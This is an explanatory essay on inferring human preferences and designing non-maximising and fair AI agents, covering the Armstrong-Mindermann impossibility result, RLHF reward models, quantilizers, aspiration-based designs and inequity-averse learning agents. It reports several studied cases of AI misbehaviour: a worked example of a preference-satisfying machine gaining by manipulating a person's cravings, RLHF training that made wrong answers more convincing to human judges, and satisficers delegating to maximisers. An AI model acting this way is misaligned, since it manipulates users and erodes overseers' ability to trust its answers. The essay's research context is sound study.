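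Evans and colleagues also showed the program three lunches by the same person, who had doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café. A version without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54 percent chose the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split. A separate experiment supports the program better. Its 120 participants, who had already seen the walker go to the café twice, rated temptation as the best explanation of both the late turn and the detour.

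These experiments compare the program with human observers, who could also be wrong about the walker. The program assumes that the values without delay, 8 and 5 in Alice's case, are what a person really wants. Alice might disagree while standing outside the doughnut shop, and her behaviour alone can't show whether the program is right.

### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a goal combined with a decision procedure, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Their argument runs as follows:

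1. Suppose the observer already knows what Alice would do in every possible situation, so watching her any longer would add nothing.
2. Pick any goal at all, such as getting rained on. Combine it with a procedure that ignores goals and simply does whatever Alice does. This pair fits her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour rules out no goal.
3. The observer could try to exclude such absurd pairs by preferring the simplest one, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
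4. Any pair that fits can generate Alice's behaviour. Its description therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
5. An absurd pair can be almost that short. It needs only a description of the behaviour and a goal of nothing.
6. The true pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

Reversing both the goal and the procedure also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the description. Someone who pursues a goal competently therefore behaves the same as someone who wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes. The table gives four explanations of Alice's lunch, each of which would lead a helpful assistant to act differently.

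| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy lunch | Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | Suggest a route without doughnuts |
| Whatever she is doing at each moment | Always does what she wants most right now | Leave her alone |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed script | Anything, since no outcome matters |
| To avoid a healthy lunch | Acts against her own wishes | Keep her away from the café |

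Some ambiguities in preference inference are harmless. For example, doubling all of Alice's utilities changes neither her choices nor the assistant's. But the ambiguity between goals and biases can be very harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever an assistant does, there is some possible goal for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

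Armstrong and Mindermann call step 6 a conjecture and support it informally, for instance by pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational. The length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but they would have to know the true pair first.

### Which assumptions narrow down the answer?

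People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. A machine needs some assumptions of this kind too.

Asking Alice does not avoid the problem, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the machine has to assume that she is sincere and understands herself. Observing her brain activity might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and his confidence may have convinced her that he has the better hand. An observer who could see which calculation she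 was making could distinguish these explanations, but only if they knew what the signals in her brain stood for.

Shah and colleagues tried to use weaker assumptions. They assumed that a person uses the same decision procedure in similar tasks, but this alone still allows the reversed explanation. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

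They tested these assumptions on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid looking for rewards. There were six kinds: optimal, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each kind came with and without random errors, making twelve in all. A neural network learned the decision procedure from 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a planner could collect by using the inferred goals.

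| What the machine assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People's goals are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Only that people plan in the same way across tasks | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what the impossibility result would lead one to expect.

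However, the neural network that learned the procedure planned only approximately, which reduced the reward it recovered. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, and the learned planners recovered less than 90. The exact planner wrongly assumed that people were unbiased, but it still did better with all five biases as long as people made no random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their averages are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests, since the exact planner recovered only 8.7 percent of the reward for a noisy but otherwise unbiased person and averaged 71.9 percent overall.

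Another possible assumption is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that this assumption may avoid the impossibility result, because it makes some mistakes more plausible than others. Giving up on a long calculation, for example, is more plausible than systematically working against one's own goals. The assumption also gives a machine a reason to trust choices that people made after long thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this route, but thought it extremely difficult in practice and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection applies only if the modeller explains biases by what helped our ancestors reproduce, not if the modeller measures how long people think and what they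 remember.

### Mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices

A wrong model of how people choose can be worse than no observation at all. Suppose an observer thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer the café or the doughnuts, with a utility gap of 1 either way. The observer also assumes that she is noisily rational with a precision of 1, which means she would choose the better option 73 percent of the time. After seeing her eat doughnuts ten days in a row, the observer would put the odds that she prefers doughnuts at about 22,000 to 1, while someone who had never watched her would still give the café an even chance.

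In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead to produce simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses, or convinced that they controlled random events. Treating these people as noisily rational sometimes gave worse estimates of their goals than ignoring their behaviour. A machine that knew the type of bias but only its approximate strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

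When the machine had a correct model of how people made decisions, it could often learn more about what they wanted from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In small random environments with 64 possible goals, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which a person's behaviour revealed more about their goal than perfectly rational behaviour did.

In one example, a car is behind slower traffic. A rational driver merges and stays in the lane whether or not she cares about speed, because overtaking would not benefit her in the end. A short-sighted driver stays in the lane if she doesn't care about speed, but starts to overtake if she does. An observer can therefore learn whether the short-sighted driver cares about speed by watching her, but can't learn this about the rational driver.

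Random errors can also reveal how strong a preference is. If someone always picks tea over coffee, an observer learns only that they like tea more. If they pick tea 73 percent of the time, an observer who knows how error-prone they are can also tell roughly how much more they like it.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) worked out mathematically which errors in the model are dangerous. The noisily rational model can be quite wrong about how often people slip and still identify what would be best for them, as long as their most frequent action in each situation is the best one. But a wrong assumption about how people discount the future, or about what they expect their actions to lead to, can make this model and the other standard ones infer the wrong goals. Alice violates the assumption about discounting, and the graduate student violates the one about expectations. Skalse and Abate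 showed in 2024 that even slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred goals.

All these studies use simulated people or mathematical proofs. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers cannot check an inferred goal against a real person's true goal, because they would have to infer the true goal too.

A person's mistakes may also be temporary. Someone new to a city might take a slow bus for a week before discovering the tram, and a machine that treats those early rides as informed choices will infer that they like the bus. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a machine that watches someone who is still learning. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero, or that their behaviour approaches noisily rational choice. For each case, they prove either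 that some inference methods have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible. These assumptions suit the newcomer, but not Alice, who may give in to temptation all her life.

### What do comparisons between answers measure?

Developers of today's chatbots infer much of what people want from comparisons instead of actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

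The reward model usually relies on the noisy-choice formula. If people pick answer A over answer B three times out of four, A's score should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. But the same proportion can arise for several reasons:

- **Uncertainty:** Everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes slips.
- **Disagreement:** Three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.
- **Systematic error:** B is correct, but A sounds more confident and most people don't check.
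- **A narrow question:** A follows the instructions more closely, which is what the developers asked about, but B would be more useful to the person.

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but not the other three problems. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) proved that, when people disagree for reasons missing from the reward model's input, the standard method combines their views as a voting rule called the Borda count would, so developers who use it have chosen a voting system, perhaps without realising.

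Training a language model on human feedback can worsen the systematic errors people make when judging its answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way and then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The answers were no more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and 18 points on programming tasks. People who stop checking once an answer looks good enough are satisficing, and the training had rewarded answers that passed their limited checks.

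A language model could instead interpret what people do using what it has learned about them. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three other models, using a large set of human choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than they actually do. But when the models inferred someone's preferences from their choices, their inferences were very similar to those of human judges, who also tend to assume that others act rationally.

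This finding weakens the case for using human judges as the standard, as Evans and colleagues did, because a program could agree perfectly with the judges and share their mistakes. The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old, and developers can train a model on psychological experiments to predict choices better. But a better prediction of what Alice will eat does not show which lunch she would endorse.

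### Estimating values and norms from ultimatum offers

Researchers in Delft tried to infer social motives as well as tastes. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, combined the value agents and norm agents from the earlier simulations of the ultimatum game into one agent. As proposer, it demands:

$$d = w\, d_{\text{value}} + (1 - w)\, d_{\text{norm}}$$

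Here *d*<sub>value</sub> is what a value agent would demand, given its balance between wealth and fairness, and *d*<sub>norm</sub> is what a norm agent would demand, given the replies it has seen. The weight *w* is how much the agent follows its own values instead of the norm. A second program estimates both *w* and the balance between wealth and fairness from the agent's play.

Suppose the agent demands 620 out of 1,000 when the norm is 560. It may be following only its values, with a value demand of 620. Or it may give equal weight to the norm and a value demand of 680, since 0.5 × 680 + 0.5 × 560 = 620. If refusals then lower the norm to 500, an agent that follows only its values will still demand 620, while one that weighs both equally will demand 590.

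When the observing program had seen fewer than four rounds, an average of 69 combinations explained the agent's demands equally well. After ten rounds, it had narrowed these to one in 57 percent of cases. Letting the program take the responder's part and choose its replies to shift the norm raised that figure to 87 percent, but took about eight extra rounds. Asking the agent what it would have demanded if an earlier reply had been different instead raised the figure to 84 percent, with about two questions.

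The program did this well only because it had just two numbers to find and knew the agent's exact formula, which nobody has for a real person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that people might struggle to imagine how they would have reacted to a different reply several rounds ago. Still, the experiment suggests that a machine can learn more from a few well-chosen questions than from many similar choices.

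### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should not aim to satisfy people's preferences, even if they could infer them accurately. They object to the views, which they call "preferentist", that preferences adequately summarize human values and that satisfying them is the goal of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

Part of their argument is that people form preferences by judging options against values such as honesty or beauty and deciding how to trade these off. A record that Alice prefers one film to another doesn't show why. If she liked the first film for its humour, a machine should recommend other comedies, but not if she liked it for its politics.

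They also point to options that people cannot rank, such as a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A scalar reward, which scores each option with one number, has to rank them anyway or treat them as exactly equal. A machine that optimises such a score might push people towards a career or a form of government before they have formed any preference.

The most serious difficulty is that preferences change, and a machine can change them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a machine whose only goal is to satisfy someone could have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose, with invented figures, that helping a person as they are is worth 10. The machine could instead get them hooked on some easily satisfied pleasure. It assigns a 1 percent chance to the new craving counting as what the person really wants, in which case satisfying it is worth 1,000. Otherwise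 the result is worth 5. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the machine manipulates the person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. But they object to using one for an assistant that helps a person with everything over many years.

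Stuart Russell defends preferences in *Human Compatible* (2019), using the word to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. By this definition, Alice's reasons for liking a film and her wish not to be manipulated are preferences too. Russell also wants machines to remain uncertain about what people prefer, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction. His broad definition makes inference harder, however, because few of Alice's daily choices reveal what she wants in the distant future.

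Others would aim for informed preferences, or what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution because it works when someone is mistaken about the facts, but not when they deliberately take up a new way of life. In that case, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

The people who negotiate agreed standards may be biased, or may leave out those most affected. A machine would also have to learn the standards from what people say and do, so it would still need a model of how people make mistakes. Even if a standard forbids an assistant to exploit temptation, the assistant still has to work out whether Alice is giving in to temptation or simply likes doughnuts.

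## Should artificial agents themselves satisfice and care about fairness?

An assistant that orders Alice's lunch needs to know about her weakness for doughnuts, but it doesn't need to have the same weakness. Whether a designer should copy a human trait depends on how the trait would affect the machine's behavior. People settle for "good enough" largely because searching takes time and effort, and a program that compares a thousand flights in a second has much less reason to stop early.

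AI safety researchers have a different reason for building agents that don't maximize. They worry that the best way to achieve a badly written goal may be disastrous. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that must make money on the stock market, but whose designers forgot to account for crashes. If the program searches hard enough for profit, it may cause a crash to make more money.

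### Why a threshold does not rule out extreme actions

Giving the program an aspiration level, such as a profit of at least €10,000, would not by itself rule out harmful plans. If an ordinary portfolio would earn €11,000 and a plan that crashes the market would earn €5 million, both meet that level. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its choice depends on the order of its search. A ceiling on profits would exclude the €5 million plan, but not a plan that crashed the market and earned €11,000.

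Asking the program to be as sure as possible of earning €10,000 makes the problem worse, because it would then be maximising a probability that every extra euro in reserve raises a little. A satisficer might also build a second program that maximises profit and let it do the trading, since, as MIRI points out, maximising can be a very effective way to meet a threshold.

### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

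Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed in 2015, limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a base distribution, such as the actions that human traders take, weighted by how often they take them.
2. Rank these actions by expected utility and keep the best fraction *q*, measured by probability.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

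With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer discards nine tenths of the probability, so each remaining action becomes ten times as likely as before. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. If *c* is the harm an action causes, and harm is never negative, then:

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{E_{\text{base}}[c]}{q}$$

If the expected harm from human traders is 0.001, the expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. It is that high only if all the harmful actions are in the most profitable tenth. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, only that the base distribution seldom leads to harm. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, this is the important part of Taylor's work. She proved that a designer who knows nothing else about the harm cannot do better than quantilize.

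The bound also addresses the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximiser. If human traders rarely hand their accounts to an all-powerful profit-seeking program, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

However, the bound limits benefits as well as harm. If one in a million human attempts at some medical problem succeeds, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 succeeds at most once in 100,000 attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the method takes a lot of computing for the advantage it brings.

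The protection also weakens when the agent makes a series of decisions. Three choices with *q* = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely, so an expected harm of 0.001 could rise to as much as 1. Taylor showed that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

A discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A simple approximation is to draw *N* actions from the base distribution and take the best. This makes any action at most *N* times as likely, so ten draws give the same tenfold limit. Chatbot developers already do something loosely similar when they penalise a model in training for moving away from its starting point, but their penalty applies to the average departure and does not cap how much likelier a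 single rare answer can become.

### Targets instead of objectives

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues on the SatisfIA project want to avoid utility functions altogether, because they suspect that a very capable machine could not safely maximise any of them. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* explains that people have never agreed on universal values, and that a complete statement of such values might be too complicated for anyone to check that a machine was following it.

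*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes the project's algorithm. The user specifies a set of acceptable results instead of a score. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. Ten apples for €8 and ten oranges for €10 are equally acceptable.

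Suppose a fundraising agent has a single measure, the money it raises, and must raise €6,000 on average. A concert can raise between €7,000 and €9,000, depending on what the agent does afterwards, and a raffle can raise between €2,000 and €5,000. Neither range includes the target, so the agent sets a target of €7,000 for the concert and €5,000 for the raffle, then tosses a coin to choose between them. The average is 0.5 × 7,000 + 0.5 × 5,000 = €6,000. If the coin selects the concert, €7,000 becomes the new target and the agent repeats the procedure for its next decision. An agent that had to raise at least €6,000 could always choose the concert and then aim for €9,000.

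Dima and colleagues proved that their agent meets any achievable target. Once the agent has a few reference strategies, the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves and their outcomes. They could not prove how long it takes to find those strategies, but it was quick in their simulations.

An agent can usually reach a target in many ways, and it can use this freedom to act cautiously. The paper suggests favouring actions that stay close to what people normally do, or that keep the agent out of positions from which it could severely disrupt its surroundings. It advises only making safer actions more likely, rather than fully optimising any of these safety measures, because full optimisation would bring back the original problem.

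The guarantee covers only the average, so an agent that raised nothing half the time and €12,000 the other half would also meet the target. Dima and colleagues suggest that agents prefer actions whose results vary less. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument is reasonable for a task like buying fruit, but not when the target is so demanding that most ways to reach it are harmful.

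The algorithm is not yet ready for practical use. It needs a complete model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can revisit, and the experiments with learning agents are preliminary. SatisfIA also assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand, which rules out a single large network such as a language model. The project has not yet addressed the possibility that an agent with modest targets gets someone else to maximise.

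### Minimum standards for a language model's answers

Satisficing can be added to existing language models without retraining them. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade and colleagues, 2025) describes SITAlign, which makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping other qualities, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. It works as the model generates each answer.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each candidate token *z*, SITAlign estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be, and writes these estimates as *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) and *Q*<sub>2</sub>(*z*). It then adjusts the model's original probabilities, *p*<sub>0</sub>:

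$$p(z) \propto p_0(z)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_1(z) + \lambda Q_2(z)}{\tau}\right)$$

The parameter τ controls how close the model stays to its original behavior. The weight λ is zero when the answer is expected to be harmless enough, and rises when it is not. A fixed weight would keep reducing helpfulness to make an answer more harmless, even when it was already harmless enough.

To find a sensible minimum, Chehade and colleagues had a program score a small model's answers for harmlessness, from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same answers. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. With a minimum for harmlessness, SITAlign beat the best existing method for combining several goals by 22.3 percent, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful. The advantage was about 10 percent when the minimum was for humour.

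Up to a tenth of the answers that pass such a standard may still be harmful, which might be tolerable for a chatbot's tone, but not for instructions on mixing medicines. The constraint also applies to an expected score, so an even chance of −2 or −22 satisfies it just as well as a certain −12. SITAlign also approximates λ, because calculating it exactly at every token would take too long. It still maximises helpfulness, and applies Simon's minimum standards only to secondary goals.

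Such methods also risk changing answers that were already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proposes filtering out only the tokens that fail a safety test, to preserve the original model's style and helpfulness elsewhere.

### Guilt and envy in shared-resource games

Fairness has been easier to build into learning agents than satisficing, because inequity aversion is defined by a formula. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built this formula into agents that played two video games about collecting apples in groups of five.

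In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, but an agent that stays in the orchard picks more apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The group does best if all the agents hold back, although each gains at first by picking quickly. In both games an agent can fine another, losing 1 point itself while its target loses 50. Ordinary learning agents, rewarded only for their own apples, did badly in both games.

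The original formula compares final payoffs, but in these games one agent may eat an apple several seconds before another. The researchers therefore compared running totals in which recent apples count for more than old ones:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + r_t$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at time *t*, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how quickly earlier rewards lose weight in the total. Each agent could see everyone's totals and lost reward in proportion to how far its own was ahead of the others (guilt) or behind them (envy).

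| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large benefit if most of the group has it | Small benefit when all five agents have it |
| **Envy** | No benefit | Large benefit, even if only one of five has it |

In Cleanup, guilty agents soon learned that clearing waste was the fastest way to reduce their lead, because it made apples grow for the others. In successful groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Envy did not help there, since fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, an envious agent fined those who picked apples too fast, and the fined agents learned to slow down.

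When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy, the benefit disappeared. They concluded that these motives help because they penalize the agent immediately for conduct that hurts the group only much later, when the agent could no longer connect the harm to its conduct.

Envy led the agents in Harvest to eat many more apples, but they lost a large part of the gain to fines. In another game, envious agents with half as many apples as their neighbour destroyed the neighbour's remaining apples, though they got none by doing so. A designer who builds envy into an agent because it sustains cooperation in one setting may find that the agent destroys things in another.

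The agents also differed from people. The strongest results came with an envy parameter of 5 and a guilt parameter of 0.05, whereas Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for people were about 0.5 and 0.3. The designers chose the values that worked best, which is a reasonable way to build a machine but provides little evidence about human fairness.

### Can others exploit a fair agent?

Guilty agents are easy to exploit. In Cleanup, a selfish agent could stay in the orchard while guilty ones worked, so guilt worked only when a large majority of agents felt it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Real markets and roads will include agents from many companies, and no designer can ensure that most of them feel guilty.

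One response is to train agents among partners with different motives. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. A competitive person wants to be ahead, a prosocial person wants the group to do well, and an altruist puts others first. The researchers gave each learning agent a target for this division. In two games, agents from mixed populations learned strategies that performed better and worked in more situations than those of agents from uniform populations.

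*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) continues this work. It presents learning to respond to varied partners as a promising way to prepare an agent for strangers, since an agent that can't adapt to them will miss chances to cooperate. Varied training seems more useful than giving every agent the same level of guilt, though both studies used simulated games in which the designers chose the range of partners.

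It is harder to decide whose payoffs an agent should compare when it acts for a person. The agents in Cleanup ate the apples themselves, but a shopping agent consumes nothing, so its user pays for any generosity.

An agent might buy a used car for someone who would pay up to €10,000, from a dealer who would accept €8,000. Splitting the gain equally gives a price of €9,000. But the agent cannot see the dealer's lowest price. If the dealer falsely claims that it is €9,000 and the agent trusts the claim, the agent will offer €9,500, which costs the user an extra €500. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by letting every agent see the others' rewards.

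An equal split of the gain may still be unfair. Unless the designer adds wealth to the formula, it doesn't distinguish between a pensioner buying the car and a large company selling it. The formula also leaves out people outside the deal, such as neighbours who will breathe the car's exhaust. Fairness towards a trading partner can harm others, as when two sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high. A designer who wants a fair agent therefore has to decide whose interests count, a question that doesn't arise for human players in an ultimatum game.

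### Conduct that follows from a role

An artificial agent could follow norms instead of comparing payoffs. A pharmacy assistant could follow the rules of its role, such as refusing to sell prescription drugs without a prescription, regardless of who would gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour such standards, and Dignum and Dignum's context-first architecture starts from them.

Such conduct is easy to predict and hard to exploit, because a customer can't talk the assistant out of a rule by claiming to be worse off. But it depends on rules that people wrote for situations they foresaw. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an 87-year-old with heart problems who must decide whether to have chemotherapy for bone cancer. The treatment might add a year to the patient's life but prevent them from seeing family for much of it. The patient's partner wants to try everything, while the patient may feel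 that it is time to die. There is little data on such cases and no rule that settles them, so a useful assistant would have to help the patient work out what matters most to them.

They also cite the European guidelines for trustworthy AI, which apply rules to each stage of an agent's work. The agent should notice everything relevant to the rules, consider only plans that comply with them, and take only actions that comply. Within those limits it can plan by any method, including maximising expected utility.

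### Agents that explain why they broke a norm

People sometimes break a norm for a good reason, and others often accept the reason. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, tried to build agents that can do both. In their example, Bella comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic because she has eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella tells her only that the office is safe. Alice accepts this, and Bella keeps her skin condition private.

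Exanna agents learn rules of the form "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask". To justify an action, an agent states the rule behind it but leaves out private facts unrelated to its own values or the listener's. The listener adds the remaining facts to its beliefs and accepts the explanation if it would then have acted the same way.

The researchers simulated 200 agents who met at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. Half of the agents valued only health, and the other half valued only freedom. The table compares Exanna with agents that shared everything they knew and with agents that shared their whole rule.

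| | Share everything | Share the whole rule | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, including others' reactions (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |

Tzeng and colleagues describe the effect on acceptance as large, because it was consistent across simulations, but a gain of two percentage points is small in practice. The benefit for privacy is clearer. The simulated agents could identify one another's values, of which there were only two, whereas a real assistant would have to guess them.

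Choosing reasons to suit the listener could also mislead them. An Exanna agent that values freedom leaves the risk of infection out of its explanation when it talks to a listener who also values freedom. If that risk was part of the rule behind its choice, the listener gets an acceptable explanation that omits something important. A designer who used this method for real decisions would also need a rule about what an agent must disclose.

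The agents weight each payoff by how much they value it, but they still choose the option with the highest weighted payoff. An agent needs a record of its reasons to explain itself to others, and a utility function can provide one.

### Defining social intelligence through regret

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, keep individual rationality and add what an agent needs to be a good partner. They set two requirements for an agent that plays the same game many times with one other agent. It must do nearly as well as it could have, whoever its partner is, so that nobody can exploit it for long. And two agents of this kind must not settle for a stable outcome if another stable outcome would be better for both.

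The first requirement uses regret, which here is a measure of lost payoff and not an emotion. If the agent chose *a<sub>t</sub>* in round *t* and its partner chose *b<sub>t</sub>*, the agent's regret after *T* rounds is:

$$R = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(a_t, b_t)$$

*G* is the agent's payoff, so regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round.

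The second requirement matters in games with several stable outcomes. Suppose two delivery robots can meet at the front door, which is worth 2 to each, or at the back door, which is worth 1 to each. If they go to different doors, both get 0. Once they are meeting at the back door, neither robot gains by switching unless the other does too, so two individually rational robots could keep meeting there forever.

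Loftin and colleagues show how to build an agent that satisfies both requirements. It starts with an agreed convention, such as meeting at the front door, and follows it while its regret stays low. If regret passes a set limit, the agent permanently switches to a learning method that protects its own payoff.

The guarantee is much stronger in long relationships. One version measures regret against a simple learner that responds to its partner's past choices. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, the average loss per round is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about 0.06 over 10,000 rounds. Over 100 rounds the bound is about 0.6, which guarantees very little.

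Both agents also have to follow the same convention. A group could open each game with a secret sequence of moves and refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't know it, and its members would still count as socially intelligent. Loftin and colleagues leave open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with every such group.

Their definition has a further limitation. It covers only outcomes in which neither player could gain by changing its choice in a single round, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only such outcome is mutual defection. If both players get 0.6 for cooperating, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, each round of mutual cooperation adds 0.4 to a player's regret. Two agents that defect forever can therefore meet both requirements. Meeting the definition protects an agent from exploitation and helps it coordinate, but doesn't produce the kind of cooperation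 that guilt sustained in Cleanup.

### When should an agent keep conflicting sources apart?

Dignum's social agent may hold inconsistent beliefs for the sake of its identity. A medical or travel assistant has no obvious reason to do so, but it often has to use sources that contradict each other, and merging them too early can do harm.

An assistant might have two hospital records for the same patient, one listing a penicillin allergy and one listing none. It could take the more recent record as true, or average the two and report a 50 percent chance of an allergy. Either way it would discard the most useful fact, that the hospitals disagree. A phone call might resolve the disagreement, and until then a doctor can choose an antibiotic that is safe whether or not the patient has the allergy.

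An agent that keeps the two hospitals' records separate need not believe a contradiction, because "the first hospital lists an allergy" and "the second hospital lists none" are both true. A rational agent could hold both beliefs and calculate whether the phone call is worth making. Belnap's four-valued logic and truth maintenance systems are useful for the same purpose, because the logic marks where information conflicts and the systems record where it came from.

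Keeping sources separate makes most sense when asking is easy, when some action is acceptable whichever source is right, or when the sources are people with different wishes. In the chemotherapy case, averaging the patient's preferences with the partner's would produce a wish that neither of them has. The assistant should know both people's wishes and that the decision is the patient's.

At other times the agent has to commit to one answer. If two timetables give different departures for the last train, a traveller needs a single time to leave home, and the earlier one is safer. An agent that booked the taxi from one timetable and the hotel from the other would fail much as Lewis did with his two maps of Princeton. Several copies of the same assistant can also make this mistake together, by giving members of a family different departure times.

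### What human-like design costs

Agents that choose at random are harder to test. If a quantilizer takes a harmful action once in 100 attempts on average, testers need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Users may also find it odd that the same request brings different results on different days. Designers can record the random numbers to reproduce a decision afterwards, but this doesn't help anyone predict it.

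Someone also has to choose which norms an agent follows. Offers in the ultimatum game differ widely between societies, and in some a generous gift creates an unwelcome obligation. An agent with a built-in preference for equal splits would seem extravagant, mean or presumptuous, depending on the society. Companies sell the same model in many countries, so a norm that suits its developers can spread far beyond the people who share it. Applying minimum standards while the model writes, as SITAlign does, at least allows different settings for different users, but the developer must still decide which settings no user may lower.

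Some human traits also lose their purpose in a machine. A person who turns down €2 out of €10 may teach the proposer to offer more next time, or uphold a norm that protects others. If an agent refuses the same offer in a single anonymous trade, its user loses €2 and nobody learns anything. A refusal rule is useful only if trading partners know about it or meet the agent repeatedly. Satisficing loses its purpose too, because a seller's agent that accepts the first reasonable offer saves its user very little effort and may miss a better offer a minute later.

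Human-like behaviour has a clearer purpose when people need to work alongside the machine. A delivery robot that waits its turn at a lift is easier to work with than one that calculates each time whether it would gain by pushing in. But the robot only has to behave as people expect, and its designer can achieve that without giving it human motives.

### A rational core with social constraints
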